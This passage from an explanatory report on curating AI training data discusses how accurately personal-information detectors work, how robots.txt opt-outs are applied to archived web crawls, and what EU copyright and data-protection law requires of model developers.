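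High recall can come with low precision. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio found up to 78% of the personal information in transcripts of maths tutoring, but only about a quarter of what it flagged was personal information. It mistook numbers in the lessons for personal data, so replacing everything it flagged would have damaged many of the exercises. Language models that took account of the mathematical context had similar recall and made up to 90% fewer false alarms.

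The accuracy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a newer trained detector, also depends heavily on the type of text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.86 on one set of synthetic personal data, 0.60 on customer-support text and 0.46 on synthetic medical and legal text. The filter did much worse on kinds of text it had not been trained on, especially in non-Latin scripts, and was best at finding information with a regular structure.

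When OpenAI's staff reviewed Privacy Filter's apparent errors, they found many cases in which the filter was right and the test label was wrong. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) therefore gives scores for both the original and the corrected labels. The corrections are reasonable, but the corrected scores could overstate the filter's accuracy, because a review that starts from disagreements between the filter and the labels won't find items that both missed.

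Even good recall for single items leaves many documents with something private in them. If a detector finds 95% of items and a document contains ten, the chance that it finds them all is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

*LeakageBench* (2026) tested three detectors, including Amazon's, on scanned pages. Each left personal information on more than 90% of the pages that contained it. Scans are harder than ordinary web text because a program first has to recognise the words. Even so, the result shows that a detector's score on individual pieces of personal information can be a poor guide to how many documents are free of it.

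How much harm an error does depends on the kind of information. Leaving a politician's name in a news story does no harm, and replacing it makes the story less useful, but a missed identity number could help someone commit fraud. LAION took the cautious approach when Human Rights Watch reported 399 links that might reveal private information about children. It could confirm only some of the links, but removed all those that were in its dataset.

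According to research cited in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, removing some personal data might also make the model more likely to memorise what remains. If so, a filter that misses some of this data would protect privacy less than the number of missed items suggests.

### Copyright and opt-outs

A classifier can't determine from the words of a poem whether a developer may use it. The same text could be on the publisher's website, on a pirate site and in a collection the poet released under an open licence. Copyright also expires at different times in different countries. Screening for legal status therefore relies on records about a document, such as its web address, its licence and the site's robots.txt file, in which the site's owner lists the parts of the site that particular crawlers may visit.

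Many developers check robots.txt only when they collect a page. The Olmo 3 team's crawler did this for its PDFs, and it didn't bypass paywalls. But a site's owner may block AI crawlers years after Common Crawl saved its pages, and the old copies remain in Common Crawl's archives.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied later refusals to earlier copies:

1. They ranked websites by how much text each had contributed to two large web datasets, and chose the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
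2. They downloaded the robots.txt file that each site was using in January 2025, if the site was still online.
3. If the file blocked at least one crawler on their list, which included those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Common Crawl, they removed the site's text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.
4. They kept the text if they couldn't find a robots.txt file.

This reduced the English dataset by about 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and the multilingual one by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion. An 8% loss would remove 40 billion tokens from the example corpus, compared with about 5 billion for the example filter for dangerous biology.

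The choice of which crawlers' blocks to check for matters as much as a classifier's threshold. In a separate count of about 2.2 million removed English documents, 82% came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler, 64% from sites that blocked Common Crawl's and only 6% from sites that blocked AI2Bot, the crawler used for Olmo 3. The count covers far less text than an 8% loss would imply, so its proportions are more useful than its totals. A developer who looked only for its own crawler's name could miss most of the sites that had refused other AI companies. Site owners who block the best-known AI crawlers probably object to the others too, but may not have heard of them.

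How a developer treats sites with no opt-out record matters even more. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, considered two rules for filtering a large collection of web images. Removing images from sites known to have opted out would discard about 2% of the collection, while keeping only images from sites in their robots.txt database would discard about 96%. The difference comes almost entirely from sites missing from the database, and a better classifier could not determine what those sites' owners want. Xu and colleagues used the 2% rule, which favours the developer.

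Some datasets keep only the address of the company that hosts an image file, not the address of the page where the image appeared, so Xu and colleagues couldn't check those images for opt-outs. A developer that wants to screen for legal status therefore has to record each document's original address when collecting it. Even then, the check can miss a copy of an opted-out article on another site, or an owner who opts out after the developer has downloaded the robots.txt files.

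A dataset with an open licence can include material with stricter terms, so Xu and colleagues checked the individual sources in mixed collections. They excluded material licensed only for research or non-commercial use, and material whose licence requires people to share adapted works on the same terms.

Respecting opt-outs seems to do little harm to the finished model so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models trained with and without opted-out text and finds no significant gap in general performance. The researchers had the resources to test only fairly small models, and they warn that the gap could grow as more owners opt out.

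Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm from protected text that their screening missed. During training, they skipped predicting about 2% of tokens. They chose these tokens based on the preceding words, so they skipped the same ones whenever a passage was repeated. This largely prevented the models from reciting planted passages word for word, even after 128 repetitions. But a model can still learn a document's content, so the method does little for an owner who objects to any use of the text.

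### What European law requires

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, people may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of online material can reserve it in a machine-readable form, such as robots.txt. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for following EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect these reservations.

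The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet this duty. Companies that sign the copyright chapter promise not to bypass paywalls when they crawl the web, and to avoid sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent, large-scale infringers. They also agree to follow robots.txt and other widely used opt-out signals, and to give copyright owners a way to complain. The promise to follow robots.txt covers the crawlers a company uses, so it doesn't clearly require developers to apply new opt-outs to old archives, as the Apertus team did.

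The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even when it is already public. It requires anyone who processes such data to have a legal basis and to collect only what is necessary for a stated purpose. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* argues that collecting billions of images in case they prove useful seems to break the second requirement. California's looser privacy law exempts much of the information that people have made public themselves.

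None of these European rules sets a minimum recall or a maximum residual rate for training data. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, but this didn't set either number. A developer can therefore say that it respects opt-outs without revealing whether it checked each site only once, years ago, or again shortly before training. To make the claim meaningful, it would need to publish the date of its robots.txt records, the crawlers it looked for, and the share of its text from sites with no record.
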